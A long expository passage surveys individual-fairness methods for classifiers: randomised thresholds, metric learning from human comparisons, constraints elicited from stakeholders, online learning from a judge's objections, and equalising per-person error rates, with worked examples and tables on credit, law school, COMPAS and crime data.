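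Suppose the cut-off for a loan is 600, and a loan is worth the effort of raising one's score by up to 20 points. Everyone who starts at 580 or above reaches 600 and gets a loan, while an applicant at 579.9 doesn't try. The jump in decisions has moved from 600 to 580. Effort now jumps there too, since the applicant at 580 works to gain 20 points and the one at 579.9 makes no effort. Zuo and Khalili prove that, if scores change at least in proportion to features, no fixed threshold can satisfy the condition for either decisions or effort, however large the constant that converts distance into allowed difference.

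A lender can limit the difference in treatment between applicants with similar scores by drawing the approval threshold at random. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 550 and 650, each extra point of score raises an applicant's chance of a loan by at most one percentage point. In general, if the probability density of the threshold never exceeds L, two people's chances differ by at most L times the difference in their scores. A similar cap applies to the difference in expected costs.

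To find the most accurate distribution, Zuo and Khalili divide the possible thresholds into K bins and solve a linear program:

minimise Σ Aₖ · pₖ, subject to 0 ≤ pₖ ≤ L and total probability 1,

where pₖ is the density in bin k and Aₖ is the error rate added up across that bin. They warn that the simplex algorithm can take exponential time in K. For this basic version there is a shortcut, though: sort the bins by error and fill the best ones up to the cap until the probability runs out. A general solver becomes necessary only with further constraints, such as demographic parity.

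They tested the method on 5,000 credit score data points generated from real score distributions and on 18,692 law school records. The unfairness ratio in the table is the largest difference in two people's chances divided by the distance between their features. The F1 score measures accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

| Data | Threshold | F1 score | Unfairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Fixed | 0.986 | 4.42 |
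| Credit scores | Random, L = 0.5 | 0.986 | 0.50 |
| Credit scores | Random, L = 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.10 |
| Law school | Fixed | 0.680 | 3.16 |
| Law school | Random, L = 1 | 0.587 | 0.56 |
| Law school | Random, L = 0.3 | 0.545 | 0.18 |

Enforcing fairness barely reduced performance on the credit data but reduced it substantially on the law school data. Scale may partly explain the difference. A cap of L = 1 spreads the threshold over at least one unit, which is a small change in a credit score but a large one in a grade average.

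The model assumes that applicants respond to a threshold after it is drawn. Two nearly identical people have similar chances before the draw, but once both face a cut-off of 600, their outcomes can again differ sharply if one is just below 580 and the other just above.

### Where the metric comes from

Zuo and Khalili measure similarity by the ordinary distance between feature vectors. This is convenient but hard to defend as a standard of fairness, because the distance changes if someone records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds. The moral justification for this approach depends entirely on the metric, and Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric's availability one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally the metric expresses the truth about who is similar for the task, and otherwise it expresses society's best approximation.

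Dwork and colleagues note that institutions already use metrics, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admissions. But a score that underrates one group also makes its members look less similar to equally reliable people in other groups, and the constraint then lets a bank treat them worse. Dwork and colleagues expect that machine learning could help set distances between members of the same group, while comparisons across groups may need human insight. Some admissions offices already adjust their metric across groups by adding points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Whether the constraint implies demographic parity depends on how far apart the metric places the two groups.

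More recent papers still treat the metric as the main obstacle. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) warns that people have to define similarity in context and that their different definitions can introduce bias. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) adds that audits need a tolerance that determines which pairs count as similar, and that most work improves the metric but leaves this tolerance vague, so two audits of the same model can reach different results.

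Comparing each person only with close neighbours places fewer demands on the metric. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) presents this as a compromise between the full condition and a tractable one. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes methods that represent the comparisons as a graph, with people as nodes and similarities as edges. Leaving out the more distant pairs may weaken the condition only a little. In the three-applicant example, dropping the constraint between x and z would change nothing, because the other two constraints already keep their chances within 0.4 of each other. The loss is greater when the data have gaps, since no chain of neighbours then connects people on opposite sides.

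### Learning the metric from people's answers

Most people would struggle to say whether the distance between two loan applicants is 0.2 or 0.3. It is easier to say whether applicant a is closer to b or to c. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) mainly asks this easier kind of question of a fair-minded expert, whom she calls the arbiter, and adds only a few questions about exact distances.

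Her method depends on the fact that underestimating a distance never makes a classifier unfair. It only makes the constraint tighter than necessary. She picks one person r as a reference point and uses

|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

as the estimate for x and y, which by the triangle inequality is never more than the true distance. If x is at 0.5 from r and y at 0.3, the estimate is 0.2. The easy questions are enough to rank everyone by distance from r, and a few exact distances then put numbers on the ranking. For 1,000 people and an error of 0.05, this takes on the order of 10,000 easy questions and 20 hard ones, where asking about every pair would take 499,500 hard ones.

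Two people at the same distance from r get an estimated distance of 0, even if they are nothing alike, so Ilvento uses several reference people and takes the largest estimate for each pair. Her main results assume that the arbiter is consistent and never changes her mind, and that multiple arbiters would all agree. A relaxed version lets the arbiter make bounded errors about exact distances and call some comparisons too close to decide.

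The assumption that people agree in their judgments is a strong one. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked people in the US who had served on a jury to rate how likely each of 200 defendants was to reoffend and to say whether they would grant bail. They kept the answers of 20 respondents. One granted bail to 76.5% of the defendants they had rated "extremely likely" to reoffend, and another granted it to none of the defendants they had rated that way.

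Wang and colleagues treated defendants with similar ratings as similar people and used three standard algorithms to learn a metric that fits the ratings. On new defendants, the learned metrics were clearly better than ordinary distance at predicting which of two people a third was closer to, but only slightly better at predicting the ratings. In a second test, they used COMPAS risk scores instead of human ratings. The error rate on comparisons was 40% for ordinary distance and 38% for the best learned metric. When the scores were further apart, the rates were 35% and 30%. These gaps are about the size of the variation between runs. The respondents also saw each defendant's demographic details, so a metric that reproduces their risk ratings will reproduce any prejudice in them.

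Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the exact distances and allow for mistakes. Their experts answer only the "closer to b or to c?" question, and they are more likely to be right when the difference is large. If the squared distances are 1 and 2, for example, the expert picks the closer person 73% of the time. The metric is assumed to be a Mahalanobis distance,

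d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ K (x − x′)),

where the matrix K says how much each feature, or combination of features, counts. A first step estimates K roughly from the pattern of answers, and gradient descent then refines it. The rough start is necessary because the problem isn't convex, and descent from an arbitrary point might not reach the right answer. Olson and colleagues prove that the error in K shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people.

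They trained classifiers to be fair under the estimated metric and then measured unfairness under the true one. Unfairness under the two metrics differed by less than 1% on all five datasets in the main comparison. But a computer generated both the true metric and the answers, so the tests confirm that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed form, but not that human judgements have that form. The number of questions is also a problem. The simulations used half of all possible triplets, which for 120 people is about 840,000 answers. At ten seconds each, that would take an expert more than 2,300 hours.

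*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) likewise treats learning a metric as the first stage of training a fair model. It also mentions methods that don't require a known metric and instead rely on someone who can recognise unfair decisions.

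## Constraints taken from people's judgements

Someone who can't quantify how similar two loan applicants are may still be able to say that a bank should treat them alike. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) turn such judgements into constraints on a classifier without first estimating a similarity metric. They doubt that researchers alone should decide what counts as fair, and want to ask what they call stakeholders, people who know the context or are affected by the decisions.

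### Four answers about a pair

For each pair of people, a stakeholder chooses one of four answers: the classifier should treat the two alike, the first person should do at least as well as the second, the second should do at least as well as the first, or no constraint applies. Either "at least as well" answer becomes one inequality, and "alike" becomes two, one in each direction. The metric condition can't express a one-way requirement because it limits the difference equally in both directions. But stakeholders can't use these answers to specify how large a difference is acceptable for each pair, as they could with a metric.

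Stakeholders can contradict themselves and each other. Suppose one says Ann should do at least as well as Ben, another says Ben should do at least as well as Cara, and a third says Cara should do at least as well as Ann. Together, these answers require treating all three equally. A classifier that gives everyone the same decision satisfies any set of such answers, so a solution always exists.

A court that jails everyone satisfies these constraints, because the judgements only compare people and don't specify what anyone deserves. Jung and colleagues accept this because they distinguish fairness from justice. They cite Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said after the Columbia University protests of the 1960s that the police had treated him unjustly, by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else.

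### The linear program

Let p(i) be the chance that a randomised classifier Q gives person i the positive decision, and let wᵢⱼ be the share of stakeholders who say that j should do at least as well as i. The task is to

minimise error(Q) over Q and the excess terms αᵢⱼ ≥ 0,

subject to p(i) − p(j) ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every ordered pair,

and (1/|A|) · Σ wᵢⱼ · αᵢⱼ ≤ η,

where |A| is the number of ordered pairs that the stakeholders judged. The tolerance γ is the gap that any pair may have before it counts as a violation. The excess αᵢⱼ is the part of the gap beyond γ, and the budget η limits the average excess, weighted by how many stakeholders want each constraint.

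Suppose the bank approves applicant i 80% of the time and applicant j 50% of the time, and half the stakeholders say that j should do at least as well as i. The gap is 0.3, so γ = 0.1 leaves an excess of 0.2. If the stakeholders judged 10 ordered pairs, this pair uses 0.5 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.01 of the budget. With η = 0, no pair may have any excess, so j's chance of approval can be at most 10 percentage points below i's.

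The budget can allow large violations, as can Rothblum and Yona's limit on the average excess. With η = 0.01, 5% of the pairs could each have an excess of 0.2, even if every stakeholder wanted the constraints on those pairs.

Jung and colleagues solve the program with the game between a learner and a player who sets multipliers. Each ordered pair has a multiplier λᵢⱼ, which raises the penalty for approving the person who is ahead and lowers it for the one who is behind. The budget has its own multiplier, τ. In each round, the algorithm allows a pair an excess when λᵢⱼ is at least τ · wᵢⱼ/|A|. It therefore first relaxes the constraints that are hard to satisfy or have few supporters.

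With n people in the data, the algorithm needs

((2C₁√(ln n) + C₂) / ν)² rounds,

where C₁ and C₂ are the upper limits on the pairs' multipliers (in total) and on τ. As with group criteria, the error is at most 2ν above the best possible, and higher limits on the multipliers leave smaller violations. For 1,000 people, C₁ = C₂ = 20 and ν = 0.05, this means about 6.3 million rounds, and each pair's gap and the average excess may both exceed their limits by up to 0.055. That overshoot is tolerable for a single pair but large for the budget.

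A second theorem covers people outside the data. If the stakeholders judge randomly chosen pairs, the average excess on those pairs is close to the average over the whole population, for every randomised classifier at once. The number of judgements required depends mainly on how complex the family of classifiers is, so nobody has to judge all n² pairs. But the constants are so large that, for linear rules on nine features and an error of 0.1, the bound only becomes useful with more than six billion people in the data. The theorem also covers only the average over pairs, not each individual pair.

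### Forty-three students and the COMPAS data

Jung and colleagues tried the method on 43 undergraduates, using COMPAS records of 5,829 defendants. Of these defendants, 46% were arrested again within two years. Each student saw 50 randomly chosen pairs of defendants and said whether the two should get the same prediction. The students could see age, sex, race, criminal history and the severity of the charge, but not whether the defendant had reoffended. They received no guidance about what fairness means. The study used only the answers "alike" and "no constraint", so it didn't test the ordered answers.

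The algorithm then trained a separate classifier for each student, with η = 0 and a range of values for γ. It typically converged within about 1,000 rounds, far sooner than the theory guarantees. All the results are on the training data.

The students' answers differed widely in how much they reduced accuracy. For some students, a slight increase in error removed most of the unfairness, while for others the trade-off was close to a straight line, which is the worst possible. It can't be worse because a bank or court can always use its most accurate classifier with probability γ and otherwise give everyone the same decision, which keeps every gap within γ. The most accurate classifier here had an error of 32%, and predicting that nobody would reoffend has an error of 46%, so at γ = 0.3 the error never has to exceed 0.3 × 32 + 0.7 × 46, or about 42%, whatever a student answered.

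Students who asked for more constraints generally got less accurate classifiers, with a correlation of 0.69 at γ = 0.3. But among those who chose about 16 constraints, the error varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Jung and colleagues expected constraints to raise error most when they paired someone who reoffended with someone who didn't, since equal treatment then makes one of the two predictions wrong. But the number of such pairs correlated less strongly with error (0.49) than the total number of constraints did.

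Together the students asked for 1,432 constraints, about two-thirds of the pairs they saw. When Jung and colleagues combined these, set γ to zero and varied η, the classifier could match the lowest error possible without constraints, with an average violation of about 25%. They conclude that roughly a quarter of the constraints, about 360, account for all the difficulty of satisfying them all without raising error.

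With a budget that large, the students' answers have no effect on accuracy because the bank or court can use the classifier it would have chosen anyway. That classifier already satisfies three-quarters of the constraints. The remaining quarter come from cases where the students disagreed with it, which are the only cases in which asking them could have changed a decision.

Tightening γ also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants, but was much more weakly related to the gaps between other racial groups. Part of this narrowing may be automatic, since moving towards the same decision for everyone narrows any gap. Jung and colleagues warn against drawing policy conclusions from the study, because the students had no stake in COMPAS. They suggest asking prison inmates instead.

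The students also had no say in the tolerance. *Elicited Adaptation* (2026) describes studies on the same data with separate questions about similarity and tolerance. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs per community, one Black and one white, for similarity. The tolerance question was whether the difference between two risk scores was acceptable for people in similar situations.

### Learning from objections over time

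Asking people about pairs in advance takes effort, and many of the pairs may never matter. A bank could instead start lending and let a judge object when the bank treats two applicants too differently. In each of T rounds, the bank chooses a randomised classifier, k applicants arrive, and the judge reviews their chances of approval. The bank wants few violations and low regret, which is the accuracy or profit it loses compared with the best policy that the judge would have accepted. If the number of violations grows more slowly than T, the violation rate falls towards zero.

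*Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (Gillen, Jung and colleagues, 2018) introduced this approach with a regulator who "knows unfairness when he sees it" but can't write down a metric. The regulator identifies every pair of people whose treatment breaks the metric condition, but doesn't say by how much. A bank keeps an estimate of the distance between each pair and solves a linear program as if its estimates were right. An objection means that the estimate for that pair was too large. If the bank treats two people as differently as its estimate allows and the regulator doesn't object, the estimate wasn't too large.

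This works quickly because Gillen and colleagues assume that the regulator's judgements follow a Mahalanobis distance, so the bank only has to learn the entries of one matrix. They count the pairs that exceed their limit by more than ε, and prove that the total is at most of order

k² · d² · ln(d/ε),

where d is the number of features. For 10 applicants per round, 10 features and ε = 0.01, this is about 69,000 pairs before constants, however long the bank keeps lending. To keep regret at about √T, ε has to shrink like 1/T, and the count then grows like the logarithm of T.

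*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (Bechavod, Jung and Wu, 2020) drops the assumption about the metric. The judge can use any measure of similarity, even a different one each round, and reports only one violating pair when there are any. A round with violations counts once, however many pairs are involved. For each reported pair, the learner adds to its training data C copies of the applicant with the higher chance of approval, labelled "refuse", and C copies of the other applicant, labelled "approve". It then runs an ordinary online learning algorithm.

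The paper gives a bound of about √T on both regret and violations, but the bound on violations depends on an assumption. C is large enough that the penalty in a round with a violation always exceeds any gain in accuracy. However, the learner can change classifiers between rounds, while its competitor is a single fixed classifier, so the learner may do better than the competitor in rounds without violations and offset the penalties from other rounds. The original proof did not account for this, and a 2022 revision adds the assumption that the learner has no such advantage. Bechavod and colleagues argue that this is plausible when every round brings similar applicants, or when the judge's views fit well with accurate prediction.

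Under the same assumption, the bank can eventually stop learning and use the average of all its past classifiers. This average can exceed a pair's limit by q/T only if at least q of the T classifiers violated that pair's constraint, so occasional violations have little effect. If applicants come from a fixed population, the average satisfies approximate metric fairness with some extra tolerance, except on a small share of pairs. Both the extra tolerance and the share of failing pairs shrink like T^(−1/4), so after 10,000 rounds each is about 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

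A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) therefore gives every refusal a loss of 1/2, which doesn't depend on the missing label. An approval has a loss of 0 if the applicant repays and 1 if they default. The difference in loss between approving and refusing is then half the true difference in error, whichever label the applicant has. Over T rounds, violations grow like T^(4/5) with an algorithm that keeps a weight for every classifier in the family, which is impractical for large families, and like T^(41/45) with a more efficient one.

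Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, improves these rates by letting the penalty for unfairness change over time. A fixed penalty must be chosen before anyone knows how strict the judges will be. If it is too low, the learner can ignore the judges, and if it is too high, the learner loses accuracy. Bechavod raises the penalty when violations occur, much as the game for group criteria raises a multiplier. He reports the violation bound for the efficient algorithm from 2020 as T^(7/9) and reduces it to T^(3/4), with regret of √T. A bank can instead choose to let both violations and regret grow like T^(2/3).

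| Paper | What the judge reveals | What counts as a violation | Growth over T rounds | At T = 1 million, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Every violating pair, but not by how much | A pair more than ε over its limit | log T | 14 |
| 2020 | One violating pair | A round with any violation | √T with the assumption, T^(7/9) in the 2024 account | 1,000 or 46,000 |
| 2022, labels only for approved applicants | One pair to which enough judges object | A round with any violation | T^(4/5), or T^(41/45) if efficient | 63,000 or 293,000 |
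| 2024, all labels | One pair that the panel's rule flags | A round with any violation | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| 2024, labels only for approved applicants | One pair that the panel's rule flags | A round with any violation | T^(5/6) | 100,000 |

Bechavod's bound of T^(3/4) also has a factor of k^(7/4)/α, where α is the smallest excess that the judges report. With k = 10 applicants per round and α = 0.1, this factor is about 560. Even if every other factor is 1, the bound only falls below the total number of rounds, T, after about 100 billion rounds. In each round, the efficient version must also approximate its randomised classifier, which takes about 97,000 training runs for α = 0.1, T = 10,000 and 95% confidence. The older method used T runs per round, so the new one needs fewer only when T exceeds about 110,000. None of the four papers tests its online algorithm on data, so the algorithms'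 performance in practice is an open question.

The constraints protect applicants only within a round, so the bank can refuse someone in March and approve an identical applicant in April without a violation. Gillen and colleagues defend this by arguing that a bank should be able to improve, and that constraints across rounds would make it impossible to keep both regret and violations low.

The judge also has to look at probabilities instead of decisions. Random draws can give identical applicants different decisions, so a judge who saw only the decisions would object to a classifier that satisfies the condition. Bechavod and Roth give an example in which every possible draw looks unfair but the randomised classifier has no violation. The 43 students in the study likewise judged predictions for defendants, while the algorithm constrained the probabilities of those predictions.

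### Judges who disagree or are biased

Bechavod and Roth replace the single judge with a panel, because the people affected may not trust any one person's judgement. A pair counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects to it. (This γ is unrelated to the tolerance in the linear program.) Suppose five judges would accept gaps of up to 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 points between two applicants. If three objections are required, the panel objects to any gap above 20 points, just as the third-strictest judge would alone. The limit would be 5 points if one objection were enough, and 50 if all five judges had to object.

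For each pair, the panel therefore behaves like one of its members, whatever classifier the bank uses. That member can differ from pair to pair, since a judge who is strict about one comparison may be lenient about another. Bechavod extends this result to every voting rule in which an extra objection can never cancel a violation. Under one such rule, a violation requires an objection from one particular expert or from any four of the five judges.

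A judge with a veto only has to name one unfair pair. Under other rules, each judge must report every pair they object to, which means checking up to 45 pairs when 10 people apply. If each judge named only one pair, they might all name different ones, and the panel would miss a pair that most of them object to.

Disagreement also weakens the accuracy guarantee. The bank's regret compares its classifier with those that no panel would have objected to in any round. If the panels change and some are very strict, the only such classifiers may be those that treat everybody alike, so low regret would not show that the bank's classifier is accurate. In the linear program of Jung and colleagues, the budget η prevents this by letting the classifier break some constraints, but a constraint that matters greatly to a small minority has a low weight, so it is among the first to be broken.

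A majority vote can overrule one prejudiced judge, but it can't remove a prejudice that most of the panel shares. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that people's characteristics, their opinions and the wording of a task can bias their answers. It aims to measure group biases in pairwise comparisons and account for them. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) uses people's judgements to test a measure of similarity. Crowdworkers see pairs of defendants whom the measure rates as very similar but whose risk scores are far apart. If they often call the difference fair, the measure does worse on the test.

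Another option is to hide the attribute that might provoke bias. *Elicited Adaptation* leaves race off the defendants' profile cards, although the task heading names the population they come from. Jung and colleagues showed race, partly so that a student who thought the police targeted minorities could give less weight to a Black defendant's criminal record. A student prejudiced against Black people could also use that information against the defendant, and the algorithm would enforce either student's judgement.

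## Equal error rates for each person over many decisions

Constraints on pairs need a metric or a panel to determine which people are similar. The definition in *Average Individual Fairness*, by Kearns and colleagues, needs neither, because it compares people's error rates over many tasks. For example, a pupil in a large city may apply to many schools, and each must predict which applicants would do well there. If the schools are wrong about one pupil 10% of the time and about another 50% of the time, the second pupil can complain without having to find a similar pupil.

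### People and tasks

In this model, people come from one probability distribution and classification tasks from another. A task f has a true answer f(x) for every person x, such as whether pupil x would graduate from a particular school. Each task gets its own randomised classifier, and a person's error rate is

error(x) = average over tasks f of P[h(x) ≠ f(x)],

where h is a random draw from the classifier for task f. The classifiers satisfy (α, β)-average individual fairness if there is some level γ such that, for a random person x,

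P[ |error(x) − γ| > α ] ≤ β.

Here α is the tolerance, β is the share of people who may be exceptions, and γ is the common error rate, which can take any value under this definition. In the previous two sections, γ was a tolerance. Two people who aren't exceptions can have error rates up to 2α apart.

Suppose five schools each make a decision about Ana, Ben and Cara. One decision is wrong for Ana, one for Ben and three for Cara, so their error rates are 20%, 20% and 60%. If the common level γ is 40%, all three rates are within 20 points of it, and the decisions are fair with α = 0.2 and β = 0. If γ is 20%, Ana and Ben are at the common level and Cara is an exception, so the same decisions are fair with α = 0 and β = 1/3. A small α therefore shows that error rates are nearly equal for almost everyone only if β is also small.

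The definition does not depend on how similar two people are. A pupil with an unusual record must have about the same error rate as one whose results are easy to predict. A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper by Kearns and colleagues called the definition closer to group fairness with groups of one than to the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues.

One obstacle to giving each person a constraint is that a single outcome is almost no evidence of their risk of a wrong decision. Having many tasks removes this obstacle, because a person's observed error rate is usually within 14 percentage points of their true rate with 50 independent tasks, and within 3 with 1,000. The other obstacle is that constraints on the people in the data don't cover anyone else. The definition therefore includes β, a limit on the share of people who are exceptions. That share is an average over people, so it can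 be estimated from a sample of them.

### The linear program

The data consist of n people, m tasks and the true label of every person on every task. The program chooses a randomised classifier for each task, along with the level γ, to

minimise the average of error(i) over all people i,

subject to error(i) − γ ≤ 2α and γ − error(i) ≤ 2α for every person i.

The program has two constraints for each person, so 200 people give 400 constraints. They are linear because error(i) is an average over tasks, and the error on each task is a weighted sum over ordinary classifiers. The program has no β because its constraints apply to everyone in the data. It uses 2α where the definition has α because a set of classifiers that is fair over all tasks can look slightly less fair on a sample of them, and the looser limit still allows that set.

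### How AIF-Learn trains the classifiers

The algorithm, AIF-Learn, plays the same game between a learner and a set of multipliers as the reduction for group criteria. Each person has one multiplier for an error rate too far above γ and another for a rate too far below it. If wᵢ is the first minus the second, the part of the Lagrangian that depends on the classifiers is

Σ (1/n + wᵢ) · error(i), summed over all people i.

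So person i has the same weight, 1/n + wᵢ, on every task. The learner can then train each task's classifier separately, using the same people and weights but that task's labels. With 200 people, the ordinary weight is 1/200 = 0.005, and the multipliers might change it as follows.

| Person's error rate in earlier rounds | wᵢ | Weight | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above γ | 0.010 | 0.015 | Mistakes about this person count three times as much |
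| Close to γ | 0 | 0.005 | None |
| Somewhat below γ | −0.003 | 0.002 | Mistakes count less than half as much |
| Far below γ | −0.010 | −0.005 | The learner trains on the wrong label, with weight 0.005 |

Equality constraints on groups can also produce negative weights like the one in the last row. Here the weight applies to a single person, whom the classifiers nearly always label correctly.

The learner also picks γ in each round. The Lagrangian contains γ only in the term −γ · Σ wᵢ, so the best choice is 1 if the wᵢ add up to more than zero and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds, the average of these choices settles between 0 and 1.

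The version of the algorithm with guarantees for new tasks splits the training tasks into batches and uses a new batch in each round. The weights in a given round then depend only on earlier tasks, so the error rates on the new batch are an unbiased estimate of the error rates those weights would produce on other tasks from the same source. If the algorithm reused its tasks, the weights could adapt to chance patterns in their labels, and a person's error rate could seem to match the common rate only because she happened to be easy to classify on a few tasks.

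When training ends, AIF-Learn keeps the weights from every round. If a new school opens, the city must obtain that school's labels for the original 200 pupils. It then trains one classifier on those labels for each stored set of weights and draws one of the classifiers at random for each decision. This procedure can classify any pupil, including those outside the data, without replaying the game. It works only if the pupils who are hard to classify at most schools are a reasonable guide to what will happen at the new one, which follows from the assumption that the tasks come from a common source.

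### What the theorems guarantee

With a target of ν for the error, the algorithm limits the multipliers to a total of B = (1 + 2ν)/α and runs for

16B²(1 + 2α)² ln(2n + 1) / ν² rounds.

For α = ν = 0.05 and 200 people, B is 22 and the algorithm needs about 22 million rounds. Each round trains a classifier for every task in its batch. With two million people, the algorithm would need about 57 million.

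After that many rounds, the average error on the training data is at most 2ν above the lowest that the program allows. The constraints may be exceeded by up to α, so each person's error rate can differ from γ by up to 3α. Kearns and colleagues prove that, for large enough samples, the guarantee also holds for new tasks, for new people and for both at once, with looser bounds in each case.

| People | Tasks | Largest deviation from γ | Exceptions | Largest gap between two people at α = 0.05 |
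|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the data | In the data | 3α | None | 30 points |
| In the data | New | 4α | None | 40 points |
| New | In the data | 5α | A share β | 50 points |
| New | New | 6α | A share 2β | 60 points |

A 60-point gap is larger than the 40-point gap in the example of the two pupils, so the final row is useful only if α is much smaller than 0.05. Limiting the gap to 10 points requires an α of about 0.008, which increases the number of rounds to around 690 million.

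The sample sizes are a bigger problem. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the number of tasks m must be of order 1/(α⁴ν⁴), and the number of people of order m · d/(α²β²), where d is the VC dimension of the family of classifiers. The number of people grows with the number of tasks because each task adds another classifier that could overfit the same people. At α = ν = β = 0.05, this comes to about 26 billion tasks and more people than have ever lived. A reviewer of the paper by Kearns and colleagues pointed out that even α = 0.25 and ν = 0.5 would take thousands of tasks. At α = 0.25, the tolerance for new tasks is 4α = 1, so the guarantee has no content.

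The theorems show that the required numbers of people and tasks grow only polynomially as the tolerances shrink. Both requirements can be met at once because, although the number of people must grow in proportion to the number of tasks, the number of tasks needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of people.

### Equal false positive rates

An error can be a refusal of someone who would have done well or an acceptance of someone who wouldn't. Two pupils can each have a 20% error rate even when schools wrongly refuse one and wrongly admit the other. An appendix to the paper by Kearns and colleagues therefore applies the method to false positives. A person's false positive rate is the share of positive decisions among the tasks where her true label is negative. The data determine which tasks those are, so the rate is still linear in the unknowns.

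In the training step, the multiplier now affects a person only on tasks where her label is negative, and its effect is larger if there are few of them. If 10 of a person's 50 labels are negative, the cost of a false positive for her on each of those tasks is

1/n + wᵢ · 50/10,

which is five times as sensitive to the multiplier as before. Her measured rate is also much less reliable, since one false positive changes it by 10 points. Someone whose labels are all positive has no false positive rate to equalise. As with groups, refusing everybody on every task satisfies the constraint.

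### The coin-toss baseline

Refusing everyone doesn't generally equalise overall error rates. If every school refuses everyone, a pupil who would do well at 90% of schools is wrongly refused by 90% of them, and a pupil who would do well at 30% is wrongly refused by 30%. Deciding by a fair coin toss gives everyone an error rate of 50% and satisfies the definition with α and β both zero.

This suggests a baseline that any method ought to beat. Use the most accurate classifiers with probability q and a coin toss otherwise. A person's error rate becomes

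q · error(x) + (1 − q) · 50%,

and every gap shrinks to a share q of its original size. In the example of the two pupils, the gap has to fall from 40 points to 10, so q is 0.25.

| Rule | First pupil's error | Second pupil's error | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate classifiers | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 30% |
| Those classifiers a quarter of the time, otherwise a coin toss | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 45% |
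| A hypothetical retrained set of classifiers | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 35% |

Coin tosses quadruple the first pupil's errors and leave the second pupil's unchanged, which is levelling down. They help only people with an error rate above 50%. The third rule has the same gap as the second rule, but achieves it partly by lowering the second pupil's errors. Retraining is worthwhile if it finds rules of this kind. If no classifier in the family is right about the second pupil more than half the time, no such rule exists, and the coin-toss mixture is already the best solution with a gap of 10 points.

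### An experiment on 200 neighbourhoods

Kearns and colleagues tested AIF-Learn on the Communities and Crime data, treating 200 neighbourhoods as the individuals. Each of the 50 training tasks was to predict a yes-or-no label for one feature of a neighbourhood. The learner was a regression heuristic, which isn't guaranteed to find the best classifier, so the proof of convergence doesn't strictly apply. The algorithm ran for 1,000 rounds, while the theory requires about 22,000 times as many at α = ν = 0.05. With only 50 tasks, the experiment must have reused them across rounds. At 50 tasks a round, 1,000 rounds take 50,000 training runs.

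The algorithm converged, and on the training data its average error was clearly lower than the coin-toss baseline's at the same level of unfairness. The fairest models had an error rate of almost 40% for every neighbourhood, while coin tosses alone would have given about the same equality with an error rate of 50%.

Whether this counts as a success depends on the neighbourhoods' original error rates. A reviewer of the paper by Kearns and colleagues observed that the fairest models equalised error rates mostly by raising them for the vast majority of neighbourhoods. The reviewer argued that if an error rate above 30% is harmful, the models trained without a constraint were among the fairest in the experiment, because they left the fewest neighbourhoods above that level.

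The held-out test used 200 other neighbourhoods and 25 features not used as training tasks. Error and unfairness were both higher than in training, but the models kept the same order, so a developer could use the training results to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. Performance worsened much less on new data than the theory would allow, but the drop was still large. The reviewer asked what fairness violations above 0.5 in an early version of the results meant, and whether some neighbourhoods did worse than random guessing.

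Chance may explain much of this. If every neighbourhood had a true error rate of 40%, its measured rate over 25 independent tasks would have a standard deviation of up to √(0.4 × 0.6/25), or about 10 points. Among 200 neighbourhoods, the highest and lowest measured rates would typically be about 50 points apart. The spread would be smaller for a classifier that randomises a lot, because its chance of error on each task is already an average over its random choices. Still, 25 tasks are too few to tell a perfectly fair classifier from a very unfair one by comparing only the highest and lowest rates.

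The training results have a related weakness. A neighbourhood with a true error rate of 40% could easily have an observed rate of 30% or 50% over 50 tasks, and the algorithm reduces these chance differences along with the real ones. It therefore gives up some accuracy for equality that won't last beyond those tasks.

A second test used synthetic data, in which labels follow one linear rule for a majority and another for a minority. The reviewer proposed a check for overfitting. Each rule classifies everyone in its own group correctly and is right half the time for the other group, so choosing between the rules by coin toss gives everyone an error rate of about 25%. If people's features don't reveal their group, no classifier should be able to equalise error rates below that level. A classifier that did so on the training data would have memorised each person's group.

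### A cap on each person's error rate

The same reviewer doubted that equality was the right goal, since a person with a high error rate may have a non-comparative complaint, which calls for a cap. The program below is a derivation rather than a published method. It treats every person as a group of one in the program that Diana and colleagues use for capping group errors:

minimise the average of error(i) over all people i,

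subject to error(i) ≤ c for every person i.

The level γ disappears, and each person now has one constraint instead of two. With a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for person i, the learner minimises

Σ (1/n + λᵢ) · error(i).

As with caps on groups, no weight is negative. The algorithm may still raise some people's errors as a side effect of giving others more weight. The rest of AIF-Learn stays the same, including the separate training for each task and the stored weights for new tasks.

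In the example of the two pupils, the original classifiers satisfy a cap of 50%. A cap of 40% rules out both them and the coin-toss mixture, but the hypothetical retrained classifiers would satisfy it. If those retrained classifiers don't exist, the program has no solution, whereas the mixture would satisfy an equality constraint.

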